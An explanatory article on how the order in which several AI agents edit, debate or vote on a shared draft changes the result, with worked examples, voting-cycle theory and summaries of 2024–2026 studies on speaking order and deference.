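# Order effects and agenda control when several AI agents revise one draft

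## How several AI agents revise one draft

People often give a report, a computer program or a decision to several AI agents instead of one. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions, role or memory, and it may rewrite a shared draft, comment on it, judge it or vote on it. A protocol sets who acts when, what each agent sees and which text counts as final. Changing only the sequence in which the agents act can change the final output, which is called an order effect. Whoever sets the sequence is the controller, which can be a person, a program or another agent. The controller's power to steer the result through the sequence is called agenda control, a term from the study of committees and legislatures, where the person who sets the order of votes can sometimes determine which option wins.

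The order in which agents edit a draft can change the result even when every agent follows its instructions. For example, two agents might edit a 120-word summary of a drug trial that fails to mention that the trial enrolled nobody over 65. One agent adds missing caveats, and the other cuts any text over 100 words down to 100. If the caveat agent goes first, it adds a 15-word sentence about the age limit, and the cutting agent then has to remove 35 words, which may include that sentence. If the cutting agent goes first, it shortens the summary to 100 words, and the caveat agent then adds its sentence, so the final text includes the caveat but is 15 words too long.

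### Agents as functions

We can treat each agent as a function that takes a draft and returns a draft. If x is the starting summary, f is the caveat agent and g is the cutting agent, then g(x) is the summary after the cut, and f(g(x)) is the summary after the cut and then the caveat. Order matters for x when f(g(x)) differs from g(f(x)), in which the caveat agent goes first. In the example, f(g(x)) has 115 words and g(f(x)) has 100, so the texts differ.

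Order also matters in arithmetic. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) tests language models on pairs of simple operations, such as adding 10 and doubling. Starting from 699, doubling first gives 1,408 and adding first gives 1,418. In another pair, which reverses a word and drops its last letter, "responsible" becomes "elbisnopse" if the reversal comes first and "lbisnopser" if it comes second. Some pairs commute, meaning they give the same answer in either order. The paper treats finding a word's antonym and translating it into Spanish as one such pair.

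Whether the order of two agents matters can depend on the draft. If the two editors start with a 60-word summary, either order gives the same result, because the text has only 75 words even with the caveat and the cutting agent leaves it alone. A test on one draft is therefore weak evidence about the next. The number of possible orders also grows quickly, from 2 with two agents to 24 with four and 40,320 with eight.

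In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe each agent as an "update operator" that turns what it has read so far into a new judgment. They call these operators "generally non-commutative", meaning that changing their order can change the result. Their experiments therefore keep the models, role instructions and cases constant and change only the order, so that differences in the results cannot come from differences in the agents.

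The notation simplifies in two ways. It treats each agent as a function, which always returns the same output for the same input, but a language model often doesn't, because it usually picks its words partly at random. Two runs in the same order can therefore produce different texts, so anyone claiming an order effect has to show that it exceeds this run-to-run variation. The notation also treats the latest draft as an agent's only input, but agents often see more. If the cutting agent can read the caveat agent's note explaining why the sentence on age matters, it may keep that sentence. In that case, x has to stand for everything the agent reads, including notes.

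### Four protocols

In the simplest protocol, agents **rewrite in turn**, starting from a task or a draft. Each agent sees the latest version, sometimes with its history, and returns a complete new version. The last agent's version is the output. The Critique mode of Researcher, the report-writing agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot, works like this with two models. According to Microsoft, OpenAI's GPT generates a report and Anthropic's Claude then reviews it. gauravanand (2026) adds in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a post on Microsoft's product blog, that the reviewing model checks the report's sources, completeness and citations and then writes an enhanced report, under a rubric that is meant to keep it from becoming "a second author".

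The second pass changes the substance of the draft. On 100 research tasks, Critique outscored single-model Researcher by 3.33 points on breadth and depth of analysis and by 2.58 on factual accuracy. But this comparison was between two models and one, with no test of GPT-then-Claude against Claude-then-GPT, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on the order.

In **debate followed by a vote**, agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own for some number of rounds, and a vote then picks the output. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies of such systems. It counts an exchange as debate only if agents working on the same task can put forward opposing arguments over several rounds. This excludes Critique, where feedback goes only one way. The review found that most of the field has settled by convention on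 one narrow pattern, in which every agent reads every other agent's exact words and a vote decides.

In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents running on different models first answer independently. In each of two further rounds, they see the others' answers from the previous round and may change their own. The majority answer becomes the group's answer. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) uses nearly the same exchange but also shows each agent its own previous answer.

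The agents in these two setups all revise at the same time, so none speaks first. Other debates have a speaking order. Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, built a framework that allows both. Under its "memory" setting, agents speak in a fixed order and see everything said so far. Under "relay", the order is the same, but each agent sees only the answer just before its own. Under "collective refinement", there is no order, and every agent sees all the other answers at once. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), citing earlier work, notes that debate does not consistently beat a single well-prompted model or a plain vote among independent answers on tasks with known answers. A designer who accepts a speaking order to get better answers may therefore not get them.

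When agents vote on **amendments against the default**, they start with an existing text, which is the first default, and a set of proposed changes. In each vote, the agents see the current default and the next proposal. If a majority prefers the proposal, it becomes the new default. Otherwise, the current default stands. The output is the default when voting ends.

In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026), six agents write the rules of their own small society, starting from a blank page. Every ten turns of a simulated game, each agent reads the current rules and may propose up to two amendments, which can add, modify or repeal a rule. The agents then vote yea or nay on each proposal or abstain, and a proposal passes if it gets more yeas than nays. All of a round's proposals go on one ballot, so each is compared with the same default, the current rules. The rounds are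 sequential, so a rule that passes in one becomes part of the default in the next. Most voting theory assumes a stricter sequence, in which proposals come up one at a time and each is compared with whatever survived the previous vote.

In the remaining protocol, agents given the same task write **parallel drafts** without seeing each other's work, and a final step combines the results. GitHub Copilot's code review, which comments on proposed changes to a program, has this structure, although its agents write lists of findings instead of whole drafts. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the Lite tier runs four reviewers and publishes a comment when enough of them flag the same issue. A real bug that only one reviewer spots can therefore go unreported. The Balanced tier doesn't count flags but has three reviewer models work separately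 and another model combine their findings, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026). Researcher also has a parallel mode, called Council, in which an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a full report and a judge model summarizes where the two agree and differ.

Votes add up to the same total in any order, but a model that combines findings has to read them in some sequence, which can affect the result. Kaesberg cites work by Yang and colleagues in which the order of the options on the ballot influenced language models' votes. Parallel drafting therefore removes the effect of the order in which agents work, but can introduce a smaller order effect when their findings are combined.

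### What the controller decides

A controller can hold up to three separate powers. The most visible is choosing **the order of agents**. In Critique, Microsoft makes this choice and put GPT first and Claude second. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher Agent Now Uses GPT and Claude* quotes the company as saying "We expect this workflow to be bidirectional in the future", so the task evidently does not require the current order.

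When agents vote on texts, the order of the proposals matters more than the order of the voters. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a mediator model controls the order of proposals. For each legislative project, it writes candidate statements that summarize the positions of a group of agents, each representing a lawmaker. The agents rate every candidate, the protocol adopts one per round, and the mediator uses their feedback to write the next set. The lawmaker agents have no direct contact with one another. The mediator can control which proposals are considered as well as their order, because the protocol can adopt only statements that the mediator has written.

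The third power is control over **the stopping point**, which can affect what the final draft says if the two editors of the drug-trial summary keep taking turns. If the cutting agent removes the sentence about age every time, the summary alternates between 100 words without the caveat and 115 words with it. It never reaches a version that both agents would leave alone, so whoever stops the process decides whether readers learn who was missing from the trial. If the cutting agent trims something else instead, the caveat survives, the next pass changes nothing, and the stopping point no longer matters.

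In Kaesberg's framework, agents discuss for three rounds by default and then vote. If they tie, they go another round, and if they are still tied at the round limit, the first agent's answer is used. When the agents are evenly split, the round limit and the choice of first agent can therefore together determine the outcome.

An order effect can be accidental, as when a program calls its agents in the order someone typed them into a settings file. It becomes deliberate agenda control when the controller picks the sequence to get a particular result. The final text looks the same in both cases, so evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as a record of how the controller arrived at the sequence. To act deliberately, a controller also has to know roughly what each order will produce. With a human committee, it has to guess how the members will respond, but with three AI agents it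 can run all six orders on the same draft and keep the result it likes.

### Majorities that run in a circle

When a protocol ends in votes, the controller's power depends on how the voters' preferences combine. Suppose three agents must choose among three drafts of a memo about a new software version. Draft A recommends releasing the software now, draft B releasing it to a small group first, and draft C postponing the release.

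| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | A (release now) | B (small group first) | C (postpone) |
| Agent 2 | B (small group first) | C (postpone) | A (release now) |
| Agent 3 | C (postpone) | A (release now) | B (small group first) |

Agents 1 and 3 prefer A to B, agents 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and agents 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority relation gives, for every pair of drafts, the one that more than half the agents prefer. Here it forms a cycle, because A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The inconsistency comes from combining the rankings, since each agent's own ranking is consistent.

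Now suppose the agents vote on two drafts at a time, each following its own ranking. If the first vote is between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it is between B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it is between C and A, C wins and then loses to B. The draft left out of the first vote always wins, so a controller who knows the rankings can get any of the three memos by choosing the order. Richard McKelvey's 1976 theorem extends this result to proposals that can vary along several dimensions at once.

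The cycle disappears if agent 3 instead prefers C, then B, then A. Draft B then beats both A and C by two votes to one. A draft that beats every other draft in a one-to-one majority vote is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who analyzed such votes in the eighteenth century. B now wins in any order, as long as the agents vote by their rankings and all three drafts come up. The controller can prevent this only by stopping before B comes up or by keeping it off the agenda.

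Cycles occur only when voters disagree in a particular pattern. Three voters can rank three drafts in 216 combinations, 12 of which produce a cycle. If every combination were equally likely, a cycle would occur about 5.6 percent of the time. With real agents, some combinations may be more likely than others, and a controller that can add its own drafts may be able to create a cycle where none existed.

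### Harmless and serious order effects

Many order effects are harmless. One order of edits may produce "nobody over 65 took part" and another "all participants were 65 or younger", which mean the same thing. The amount of changed text is a poor guide to harm, because two reports with hardly a sentence in common can recommend the same course, while losing a single "not" can reverse a recommendation. An order effect matters if it would change how someone who relies on the text acts. If the summary loses the caveat about age, a doctor whose patients are all in their forties is little affected, but a doctor with an 80-year-old patient may prescribe the drug based on a trial that never tested it on anyone that old.

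With the three memos, the order determines whether the software ships. When a system outputs only a verdict, there is no wording to vary, so any order effect is a change in the decision. For example, when Bajaj and colleagues reordered four agents, the share of approved credit applications changed.

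## Agents that rewrite the draft in turn

When agents rewrite a draft in turn, each one influences the final text only through the parts of its work that later agents keep.

### A draft as a number

Suppose a number x between 0 and 1 represents the draft. For the memo about the new software version, 0 could mean "postpone the release" and 1 "release now", with degrees of caution in between. Each editor has an ideal number p and moves the draft a fraction a of the way toward it, so x becomes (1 − a)x + ap. An editor with a = 1 replaces the draft with its ideal, and one with a = 0 changes nothing.

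Take two editors with ideals 0 and 1, and let a = 1/2. If the editor with ideal 0 goes first, it moves a draft at x to x/2. The other editor then moves the draft halfway to 1, which gives x/4 + 1/2. A draft that starts at 0 is at 0.5 after one round, 0.625 after two and 0.656 after three. A draft that starts at 1 goes to 0.75, 0.688 and 0.672. Each round divides the gap between these two drafts by four, so after five rounds the gap is less than 0.001 and the starting point hardly matters. Both drafts approach 2/3, the only position that a full round leaves unchanged. If the editor with ideal 1 goes first instead, a round gives x/4 + 1/4, and the draft settles at 1/3.

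By then, both orders produce the same alternating sequence, 1/3, 2/3, 1/3, 2/3, and differ only in where it ends. A controller who cannot change the order can therefore get the same result by stopping one edit earlier or later.

The calculation extends to n editors. Let k be the number of editors who act after a given editor in each round, so k = 0 for the last. An edit puts weight a on the editor's ideal, and each of the k later editors multiplies that weight by 1 − a, leaving a(1 − a)^k at the end of the round. Every further round shrinks it by (1 − a)^n but also adds a fresh contribution of the same size. Over many rounds the contributions add up to

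a(1 − a)^k × [1 + (1 − a)^n + (1 − a)^(2n) + …] = a(1 − a)^k / (1 − (1 − a)^n).

These weights sum to 1 across the n editors. With four editors they are:

| Fraction a | First editor | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | 24% | 26% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 13% | 27% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 90% |

The last editor's weight is above an equal share, 1/n, for any a above 0, and approaches 1/n only as a approaches 0. Adding editors doesn't remove this advantage, because the last editor's weight never falls below a. With a = 1/2, for example, the last editor always holds at least half the weight. Very light edits shrink the advantage, but they give more power to whoever wrote the starting draft. With four editors and a = 0.1, the starting draft keeps 66 percent of the weight after one round, and it takes 11 rounds to bring that below 1 percent.

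Order also stops mattering in the long run if all editors have the same ideal. The last editor can lose its advantage by editing more lightly than the others. If the first of two editors moves the draft a fraction a of the way to its ideal and the last moves it a fraction b, the last has more weight only when b exceeds a/(1 + a). When a = 1/2, for example, b must exceed 1/3. The last editor is powerful here because nobody can reject its edit, although in some voting models the last proposer has similar power even when others can reject its proposal.

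### Whether a text settles

The arithmetic assumes that an editor working alone approaches its ideal in ever smaller steps. Wu, Xu and colleagues tested something close to this in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026). They had GPT-5.5 improve the abstracts of 50 papers from the machine-learning conference ICML 2025 ten times each, starting each round from the previous revision. They measured each step by normalized edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one version into the next, divided by the length of the longer version.

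Most of the editing came early. At temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words, the average edit distance was 5.9 percent for the first revision and 0.03 percent for the tenth. Wu and colleagues counted a text as settled when two revisions in a row each had an edit distance below 2 percent and changed the word count by less than 3 percent. All 50 abstracts settled, after an average of 1.4 revisions at temperature 0 and 2.4 at the default temperature. In all ten series that Gemini 3.5 Flash judged, it chose the tenth revision over both the original and the first revision.

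At the default temperature, the edits shrank exponentially toward a floor of 0.7 percent. The part of each edit above that floor was about 40 percent as large as in the edit before. A fractional editor working alone makes each edit 1 − a times as large as the previous one, so a would be about 0.6. If two editors with different ideals both had that fraction, the one who edited last would hold 71 percent of the weight. This estimate is rough because edit distance measures how much a text changes but not in which direction.

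A program that stops at the first unchanged draft may stop before the model has finished making small edits. At the default temperature, GPT-5.5 returned 47 of the 50 abstracts unchanged at least once, but it left only 28 unchanged in the tenth revision. So it later altered 19 texts that it had once left alone.

Part of this stability may come from the instructions, which told GPT-5.5 to keep sentences that were already optimal and to avoid needless paraphrase. The experiment also doesn't show that the final text is independent of the starting draft, because each abstract had only one starting version. With fractional editors, a draft that settles no longer depends on where it started, since a given order has only one resting point. Language may have many resting points, so two drafts of the same abstract could settle into different stable wordings. The agent that wrote first would then keep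 an influence that it would lose among fractional editors.

A single fraction may not describe an editor either, because the same editor can have a large *a* for one feature of a text and a small *a* for another. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), agents passed texts along a chain, and the pull toward a typical level was stronger for toxicity than for length.

### When different models alternate

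GPT-5.5 revised only its own text, so its results don't show what happens when two models take turns. If both models would leave the same texts unchanged, the second has little to change once the first stops revising, and the order hardly matters. If each keeps changing what the other would leave alone, the draft goes back and forth, like the one that alternates between 1/3 and 2/3.

Some evidence suggests that models share preferred wordings. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text 15 times in a row. The models fell into a cycle in which each version resembled the one two steps earlier. The cycle persisted when the researchers alternated between GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Paraphrases by the other models also became steadily more predictable to Llama3-8B, which suggests that all the models were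 moving toward similar texts.

This makes sharply opposed ideals less likely when models have the same instructions. It provides little evidence about agents with conflicting roles, such as the caveat agent and the cutting agent, whose ideals differ by design. A paraphrasing task also requires every agent to change the wording, so the text is unlikely to stop changing. The cycle still shows that a stopping rule can fail if it compares each draft only with the previous one, because a two-step cycle can then continue indefinitely. Comparing each draft with the one two steps back would detect the cycle.

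Models given the same revision task can differ in how heavily they edit. In *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents*, Gooding, Lopez-Rivilla and Grefenstette (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each revise documents in ten steps of five edits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet inserted the most text and moved furthest from the original meaning, while GPT-4o edited conservatively. In a mixed sequence, a heavy editor would influence the draft more than a light one in the same position. All three models mostly proposed additions, whereas human editors often proposed cuts. If every agent in a sequence tends to lengthen the text, reordering them will not produce a short one.

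The arithmetic also lets any editor undo another's work by pushing the draft back up from 0.3. With real text, an editor may not know what to restore. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) put news articles through 100 rounds of translation out of English and back, using the small models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In one chain through Thai, an article began with a lorry driver being fined after his load fell on a bend. By the hundredth round, the text described a small car receiving compensation. The model was given only the latest version each time, so it could not recover the fine.

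The researchers also ran mixed chains, in which one of the two models, chosen at random, did each translation. These chains distorted the articles more than either model alone when translating through French. Through Thai, they did worse than Llama alone but better than Mistral alone. Because the assignment was random, these results measure the effect of mixing models and don't show whether it matters which model goes last.

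### Which model goes last

Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, tested two models in both orders on 198 graduate-level science questions. The final answers were correct 87.4 percent of the time when GPT-4o-mini, a small model, drafted and Gemini 3 Flash revised, and 57.6 percent of the time with the order reversed.

Runs without a draft explain the gap. Gemini scored 89.9 percent on its own, so GPT-4o-mini's draft did not help it, and it mostly solved the questions from scratch. GPT-4o-mini scored 34.3 percent on its own. When it revised Gemini's draft, it kept many of the good answers but overwrote others. As fractional editors, Gemini moved the accuracy 96 percent of the way from the draft's level to the level it reached without a draft, and GPT-4o-mini moved it 58 percent of the way.

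On programming problems, a weak first draft made the final code worse. Gemini solved 78.1 percent of 1,054 problems when it revised GPT-4o-mini's code, but 86.0 percent when it revised an empty placeholder. Ning and colleagues suggest that a reviser can easily replace a multiple-choice answer but is constrained by the structure of an existing program. The last model's advantage therefore depends on the task as well as on the model.

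With three agents, there are six orders to compare. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Contributes!*, tested all six with three small models: Qwen3-8B, LLaMA 3.1-8B and SmolLM2-1.7B, by far the smallest. Their system borrows from the sequential public goods game, an economic model in which players contribute in turn to something they all share and may be tempted to leave the work to others. Training rewards each agent for its own contribution and for the group's result. Only the last agent's answer counts as the output. Under partial observation, an agent sees only the answer just before its own, and under full observation it sees all earlier answers. The tests were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The percentages of correct answers were:

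| Order | MMLU, partial | GSM8K, partial | MMLU, full | GSM8K, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, LLaMA, SmolLM2 | 56 | 66 | 49 | 61 |
| LLaMA, Qwen, SmolLM2 | 48 | 71 | 44 | 72 |
| Qwen, SmolLM2, LLaMA | 74 | 91 | 77 | 90 |
| SmolLM2, Qwen, LLaMA | 76 | 91 | 76 | 90 |
| LLaMA, SmolLM2, Qwen | 78 | 93 | 72 | 96 |
| SmolLM2, LLaMA, Qwen | 75 | 95 | 69 | 93 |

Under partial observation, changing only the order of the agents moves the MMLU score between 48 and 78 percent and the GSM8K score between 66 and 95 percent. Most of that range comes from the choice of the last agent. Every order that ends with SmolLM2 does worse than every order that ends with one of the larger models. Swapping the first two agents changes the partial-observation scores by at most 8 points on MMLU and 5 on GSM8K. The comparison has one score per order and no measure of run-to-run variation, so small gaps such as 75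 against 78 may be due to chance, but gaps of 20 points or more are unlikely to be.

Liang and colleagues warn against putting a weak agent last. On MMLU, a group of three that ended with SmolLM2 scored below the 66 percent that Qwen, its best member, scored alone. SmolLM2 still did better with the earlier answers than by itself, when it scored 29 percent, or 41 percent with worked examples in its instructions. When it went last, its MMLU scores were lower if it saw all the earlier answers than if it saw just one.

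Putting the strongest model last is therefore a sensible first rule for questions with right answers, but it doesn't determine the order of the other models. With Qwen last, putting LLaMA first gave the best MMLU score under partial observation, and putting SmolLM2 first gave the best GSM8K score. Some systems let another agent choose the order. In *Adaptive Multi-Agent Response Refinement in Conversational Systems* (2025), a planner agent reads each query and a first response, then chooses the sequence of refining agents and gives its reasons. Whoever writes the planner's instructions therefore has indirect control over the order.

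### When another pass helps

If a controller can add passes, it matters whether they improve the draft. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared revision by people and by five models: Llama-3.1-405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Each person or model answered a question, then received an earlier answer, either their own or someone else's, and could keep or change it.

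People improved on average in all three tasks, but no model improved consistently. One task was to infer the 1-to-10 star rating that accompanied each of 908 film reviews. People's mean squared error fell by 17.8 percent on the second pass, while every model's rose, by between 5.1 and 29.2 percent. On a four-choice test of mathematical reasoning, the models' accuracy barely changed. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, lost 0.4 and 1.1 points on the same test. Some of the models' added error on the film ratings came from the instructions, which asked for agreement or disagreement with the earlier answer. A more neutral prompt reduced the added error but didn't eliminate it.

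The study also directly supports the idea that an editor pulls a draft toward its own ideal. The researchers had each model answer the math questions afresh several times and located the average of those answers in an embedding space, a numerical map in which texts with similar meanings lie close together. When revising, all five models moved their answers closer to their own average, while people moved slightly away from theirs. A model's "ideal" here is its habitual answer, which may be wrong. The same pull usually improved film ratings given by people, which started further from the truth, and usually worsened those given by other models.

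Tao and colleagues then ran up to five passes on the math test with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the stronger of the two. Scores improved only at the first step, and only when GPT-4o revised after seeing DeepSeek-R1's answer. The models made different errors on about 30 percent of the questions, so each could have corrected some of the other's mistakes, but further passes added almost nothing.

That result is compatible with the advice to put the strongest model last, because the two concern different questions. In the experiment by Ning and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini scored 34.3 percent without Gemini's draft and 57.6 percent with it. But the draft was already 89.9 percent correct, so GPT-4o-mini's revision made the text much worse. A controller who wants the best final text should compare the revision with the draft, and in this case should have stopped before GPT-4o-mini's turn.

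Later passes can still help when they bring in new information. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), models received exact feedback on whether their drafts met constraints such as a required length. On the length tasks, several models kept improving well into the later rounds. A further pass is therefore more likely to be worthwhile if the agent can count words or run a program's tests than if it can only offer a second opinion.

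### The power to order another pass

In many systems, a manager agent can send a draft back, which gives it some control over when revision stops. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, isolated this power in a paired experiment. Teams of five agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager) wrote business reports about 43 laptops. For each laptop, one team's manager could only comment, while the other's could order up to two revisions. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen-3.5-122B, GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3 were randomly assigned to the roles, with the same assignment in both teams.

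The reports were equally long, but those from teams whose manager could send work back contained 53 percent more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". The writers' first drafts had about as many hedges as the other teams' reports, so the difference arose during revision. In the 31 runs in which the writer revised, the second draft had 1.95 more hedges per 1,000 words than the first, while the other teams' reports averaged 3.30 hedges per 1,000 words in total. The typical revision kept 88 percent of the previous draft, so small edits to the wording produced a much larger change in how firmly the reports' claims were stated.

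This comparison of successive drafts is the strongest evidence, because the laptop, the models and the roles stay the same. Reports with more revisions also scored lower for clarity, but the managers chose which drafts to send back and may have sent weak ones back more often. The experiment also doesn't fully separate the effect of an extra revision from the effect of the manager's message, since each order to revise named what the writer should fix.

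It is less certain whether the extra hedging made the reports worse. Counting hedging words doesn't distinguish justified caution from evasion. Five AI judges rated the reports from teams with send-back authority less useful, at 4.62 out of 5 against 4.72, but two human raters who compared 20 pairs were almost evenly split. The managers also had few factual errors to catch, because 85 of the 86 reports listed every technical specification correctly. The authority to order revisions raised token use, the amount of text the models processed, by 51.5 percent.

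The change in tone matters for agenda control even if the quality stays the same. If the effect carries over to the software memo, a manager can get a more cautious recommendation without writing it or reordering the agents. It can send back a draft that says "release now" and accept the next version, which says the software "may be ready".

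## Speaking order in debates between agents

When agents rewrite a draft in turn, the last one usually has the most power, because its version is the output. In a debate that ends in a vote, the last speaker has only one vote among several. It can still win by persuading the others, but they may have already persuaded it by the time it speaks.

### The advantage of speaking first

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, measured the effect of speaking order in sequential debates, where agents speak one after another and each sees everything said so far. Each team had two agents running on a weaker model and one on a stronger model. The agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority answer in the fourth round became the team's answer. The researchers varied only whether the strong agent spoke before or after the two weak ones.

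Each of the ten teams paired one of five weak models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout, with a strong model, either Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash. Every team answered 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects; GPQA Diamond and SuperGPQA, which are at graduate level; and AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra word problems.

To measure influence, Xu and colleagues first had each model answer every question alone. They kept only the questions where the strong and weak models gave different solo answers and the debate ended on one of those two answers, which left about 45 percent of the questions. The strong agent's influence is the percentage of these questions on which the debate ended on its solo answer. Suppose the strong model alone answers B and the weak model alone answers H. The strong agent wins if the debate ends on B, and the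 weak agents win if it ends on H. If the debate ends on C, they excluded the question because neither side started with that answer. They also excluded questions on which both models gave the same solo answer, since there is no way to tell from them who persuaded whom.

The strong agent's influence was 79.84 percent when it spoke first and 58.83 percent when it spoke last. The team's accuracy, measured on all the questions, was 68.78 percent and 66.43 percent. The averages for each benchmark, in percent, were:

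| Benchmark | Influence, strong first | Influence, strong last | Accuracy, strong first | Accuracy, strong last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82.2 | 63.2 | 75.0 | 73.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.8 | 53.6 | 60.7 | 58.6 |
| SuperGPQA | 81.1 | 45.2 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| AQuA-RAT | 81.4 | 73.3 | 85.5 | 84.0 |

In 40 comparisons, covering ten model pairs on four benchmarks, the strong agent always had more influence when it spoke first. Accuracy was higher with that order in 30 comparisons, tied in two and lower in eight. A controller can therefore use speaking order more reliably to help a particular agent win than to get the right answer.

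The effect on accuracy is smaller partly because influence is measured on only 45 percent of the questions. A 21-point difference on those questions means the order changed the winner on about 9 of every 100 questions overall. A change in the strong agent's favor raises accuracy only if the strong agent was right. It lowers accuracy if the weak agents were right and has no effect if both sides were wrong.

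The experiment does not show how much of the advantage comes from speaking first and how much from not facing a majority. A strong agent that speaks last has just read two answers from the same weak model, and those answers will often agree. Placing the strong agent between the two weak ones would help separate the two effects, but the researchers tested it only in first and last position.

Debates between two agents avoid this problem because neither side has a majority. In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) ran thousands of these debates on controversial topics and told each agent to convince the other of an assigned position. The agent that opened the debate won about 68 percent of the time with Llama 3.1 405B, 66 percent with GPT-OSS 120B and 58 to 62 percent with Mistral 24B. The opener had the advantage whether it argued for or against the proposition, so the result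 can't be explained by one side having an easier case.

Some of this advantage may arise simply because the second speaker gets the first chance to concede. If both agents were equally likely to concede on any turn and debates lasted about eight turns, the first speaker would win about 54 percent of them. That could account for up to half of the smallest advantage, but much less of the advantage with Llama or GPT-OSS.

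### How a late speaker loses its answer

In one debate in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, an agent gave up its correct answer after two weaker agents spoke first. The question asked which measurement determines the choice of a standard profile for a key, the small metal part that locks a gear or pulley to a shaft. Alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly chose the diameter of the shaft, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the thickness of the key. In the debate, two Flash-Lite agents spoke first and both chose thickness. Gemini 2.5 Flash then agreed with them in its first turn without mentioning the shaft's diameter, so the weaker agents never saw the correct answer, and all three kept the wrong one to the end. Losing private judgments in this way can produce an information cascade, in which each new agent follows the earlier ones.

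Whether a model defers to another can depend on whether it has already given its own answer. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judge who was at fault in 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum. In one protocol, two models gave their verdicts at the same time, then read each other's and could revise their own. In the other, the models spoke in turn, and the researchers tested every order.

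When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1 percent of its debates with Claude and 0.6 percent of those with Gemini. It yielded far more often when it spoke second. When Claude spoke first, nearly 90 percent of debates ended in agreement in the first round, compared with 66 percent when the two answered independently. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, only about 40 percent did, so Claude did not follow GPT-4.1 and may even have moved away from GPT-4.1's verdict.

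Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate an agent's tendency to repeat its own previous verdict from its tendency to copy verdicts given earlier in the same round. GPT-4.1's odds of giving a particular verdict rose by a factor of 9.2 for each earlier speaker who had given it. The factor was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude, so earlier speakers had almost no effect on Claude. In similar debates with DeepSeek-V3.2, an earlier verdict roughly halved the odds that DeepSeek would give the same one.

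The size of the first speaker's advantage depends on who speaks next. In debates among all three models, when GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude third, more than 70 percent of disputes ended with GPT-4.1's preferred verdict, which cleared the person who had posted the story. When Claude spoke second, the debates no longer leaned toward that verdict. Someone who sets the speaking order and wants the first speaker to win would need to follow it with an agent that tends to agree.

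It is uncertain how well these findings carry over to stronger models. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate once and warn that newer models, which reason at length before answering, may behave differently. The strongest model that Xu and colleagues tested was Gemini 3 Flash. They found that the influence lost by speaking last shrank by about 0.4 points for each extra point by which the strong model outscored the weak one when each worked alone. If that pattern holds for newer models, order would affect influence most among models of similar ability, even if all of them are very capable. In the same analysis, Xu and colleagues found no significant link between this gap in scores and the effect of order on accuracy.

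### Making the late speaker less agreeable

Xu and colleagues also tried to restore the strong agent's influence when it spoke late by changing its instructions but not its place in the order. They told it that it was low in agreeableness, one of the "Big Five" personality traits in psychology. They also told it to challenge flaws in the other agents' reasoning and to keep its answer unless it saw strong evidence against it. In the debate about keys, the strong agent then defended the shaft's diameter, and both weak agents switched to that answer in the second round.

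The researchers tried several versions of this remedy, always with the strong agent speaking last. The changes, in percentage points compared with no personality instructions, were:

| Instructions | Strong agent's influence | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent less agreeable | +9.55 | +1.64 |
| Strong agent more agreeable | −11.07 | −5.13 |
| Weak agents more agreeable | +3.76 | −0.02 |
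| Weak agents less agreeable | −4.84 | −2.42 |
| Strong agent less agreeable, weak agents more agreeable | +12.60 | +0.80 |

When the strong agent spoke last, it lost influence and accuracy fell. Making only that agent less agreeable recovered less than half of the lost influence but about 70 percent of the lost accuracy. Making the weak agents more agreeable as well increased the strong agent's influence further but erased about half of the gain in accuracy.

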